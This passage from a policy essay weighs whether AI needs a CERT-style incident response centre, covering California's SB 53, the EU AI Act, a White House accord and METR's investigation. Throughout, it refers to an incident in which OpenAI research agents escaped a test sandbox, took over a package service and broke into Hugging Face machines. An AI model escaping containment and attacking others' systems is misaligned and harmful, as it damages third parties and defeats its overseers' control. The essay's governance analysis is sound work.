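| White House accord | First deadline on 31 December 2026 | None; the accord is not binding | A task force under two federal officials |

The closest descendant of CERT/CC is the AI Security Incident Response Team at Carnegie Mellon University. According to the university's *Software Engineering Institute Establishes AI Security Incident Response Team*, the team analyses and responds to threats and security incidents that come from advances in AI, and leads research on handling them.

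The White House called for the information-sharing centre in its July 2025 AI Action Plan. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the plan assigned it to the Department of Homeland Security, the Commerce Department's AI standards centre and the Office of the National Cyber Director. In February 2026, Nick Andersen of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) said that talks were continuing but that he knew of no completion date, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026). By comparison, DARPA opened CERT about five weeks after the worm. For now, companies can share AI security incidents through a voluntary process described in a CISA playbook (2025).

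The European Union's AI Act requires the makers of the most powerful models to report incidents (CGTN, 2026). California also requires reports, but its law did not cover the Hugging Face break-in. SB 53 requires them only when an incident kills or injures someone or causes catastrophic harm, and it excludes safety evaluations, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. An analysis by the California Assembly puts the threshold for a catastrophic risk at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. At a hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the state's emergency office said the hack "did not meet the threshold".

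Legislators presumably excluded evaluations because they did not want a report each time a model misbehaved in a test built to provoke it. That makes sense if the danger stays inside the test, but once the agents left the test environment and damaged another company's systems, the exclusion protected only the developer.

California keeps the reports it receives fairly private. Developers and members of the public can file confidentially through the portal described in Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. The law, as published on the legal website Counsel Stack, exempts the reports from public records requests. Officials may share them with other parts of the state or federal government, but must first consider trade secrets and security. CERT/CC also kept its callers' names private, but it contacted other sites that an intruder had reached. A confidential report to California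 would help Hugging Face only if someone contacted it in the same way.

OpenAI asked the state to strengthen the law after the hack, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. On 18 November the state published recommendations for wider incident reporting, compulsory independent oversight and the power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). These proposals are not law. A shutdown order would have been useful in July, when OpenAI controlled every copy of its research model, but it would be much less useful against weights that people had already downloaded.

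Federal arrangements rely on the AI companies' cooperation. In October, President Trump put the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission in charge of a new AI task force (Ruberry, *Trump unveils AI task force*, 2026). The task force told AI companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, 2026). But the accord between the administration and the companies is nonbinding, according to a report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026).

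Under the accord, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December 2026, with standards for internal controls and reviews by their boards to follow in January (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). An auditor might have questioned OpenAI's decision to continue the test on 27 June. But auditing is not emergency response, and these commitments do not give Hugging Face or the Philadelphia police an emergency contact.

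### For and against a CERT for AI

Lauren McIlvenny and Gregory Touhill, who launched the Software Engineering Institute's AI incident response team, argued in 2023 that AI needed its own response organisation. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Share Lessons from the World's First AI Security Incident Response Team*, they reasoned that somebody had to develop methods for handling incidents in AI systems and coordinate the people who would use them.

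The break-in at Hugging Face strengthens the case for a shared centre. OpenAI and Hugging Face spoke to each other without realising that they both had evidence about the same incident. If OpenAI had reported the takeover of its package service to a shared centre in early July, the centre might have recognised the service's name when Hugging Face found it among the intruders' traces. Both companies would have had to share technical details quickly, but OpenAI could then have joined the response several days sooner.

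METR's investigators wrote that they were aware their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected some of what they wrote and edited, though they stood by their conclusions. An investigator who needs an invitation has more reason to be tactful than one with a legal right of entry. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and have the most serious ones investigated, ideally by independent researchers. A commenter on the LessWrong post of METR's report went further, proposing access like that of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air crashes, and a law to compel it for severe incidents.

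One argument against creating a new body is that existing organisations could do the work. The information technology industry has for years had its own centre for exchanging threat information, the IT-ISAC. Its response to the Action Plan, *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information*, welcomed the government's interest but argued for using the existing centres. Much of the July incident fits that argument. Exposed credentials and flaws in server software are ordinary security problems, and Hugging Face removed the intruders without knowing what model they used. The government is also setting up a clearinghouse for software flaws under a June 2026 order, according to The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models*. Another office could divide the reports further and leave companies unsure where to send them.

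Expertise is a harder problem for a new body. In *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) observe that AI companies hold much of the relevant technical knowledge, and warn that governments which act too early may lock in policies that do not work. They favour letting companies design their own precautions and disclose the evidence for public bodies to check. DARPA could recruit outside programmers for CERT because the people who knew Unix best worked at many universities and companies. A centre for AI would have to borrow experts from the developers it might need to investigate.

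An outside office may also be too slow. Agents went from running commands on one Hugging Face machine to controlling several groups of machines in under 13 hours. OpenAI's new 30-minute rule can work because the people who receive the alarm can also stop the model. The office would first have to contact those people, and telephone calls were already too slow for the fastest worms of 2003.

These objections are convincing for stopping and repairing a hosted model, which only its developer can do quickly, but much weaker for notification and investigation. Existing information-sharing centres can pass on a warning, but they cannot make a developer search its records for harm to strangers, and the developer's own experts have the least incentive to publish embarrassing findings. Singer and his colleagues themselves want governments to receive fuller information about serious incidents.

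Copying CERT/CC exactly would not meet that need. CERT/CC could work without legal powers partly because its callers owned the damaged machines and could hand over the evidence. With a hosted AI agent, much of the evidence belongs to the developer, so an investigating body would need either a right to see it or the developer's cooperation. A body investigating downloadable models would have the older problem of finding whoever was running them.

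California will provide some early evidence of how much mandatory reporting reveals. The emergency office's first annual report on critical safety incidents is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. The report need not include the break-in at Hugging Face under the present threshold.
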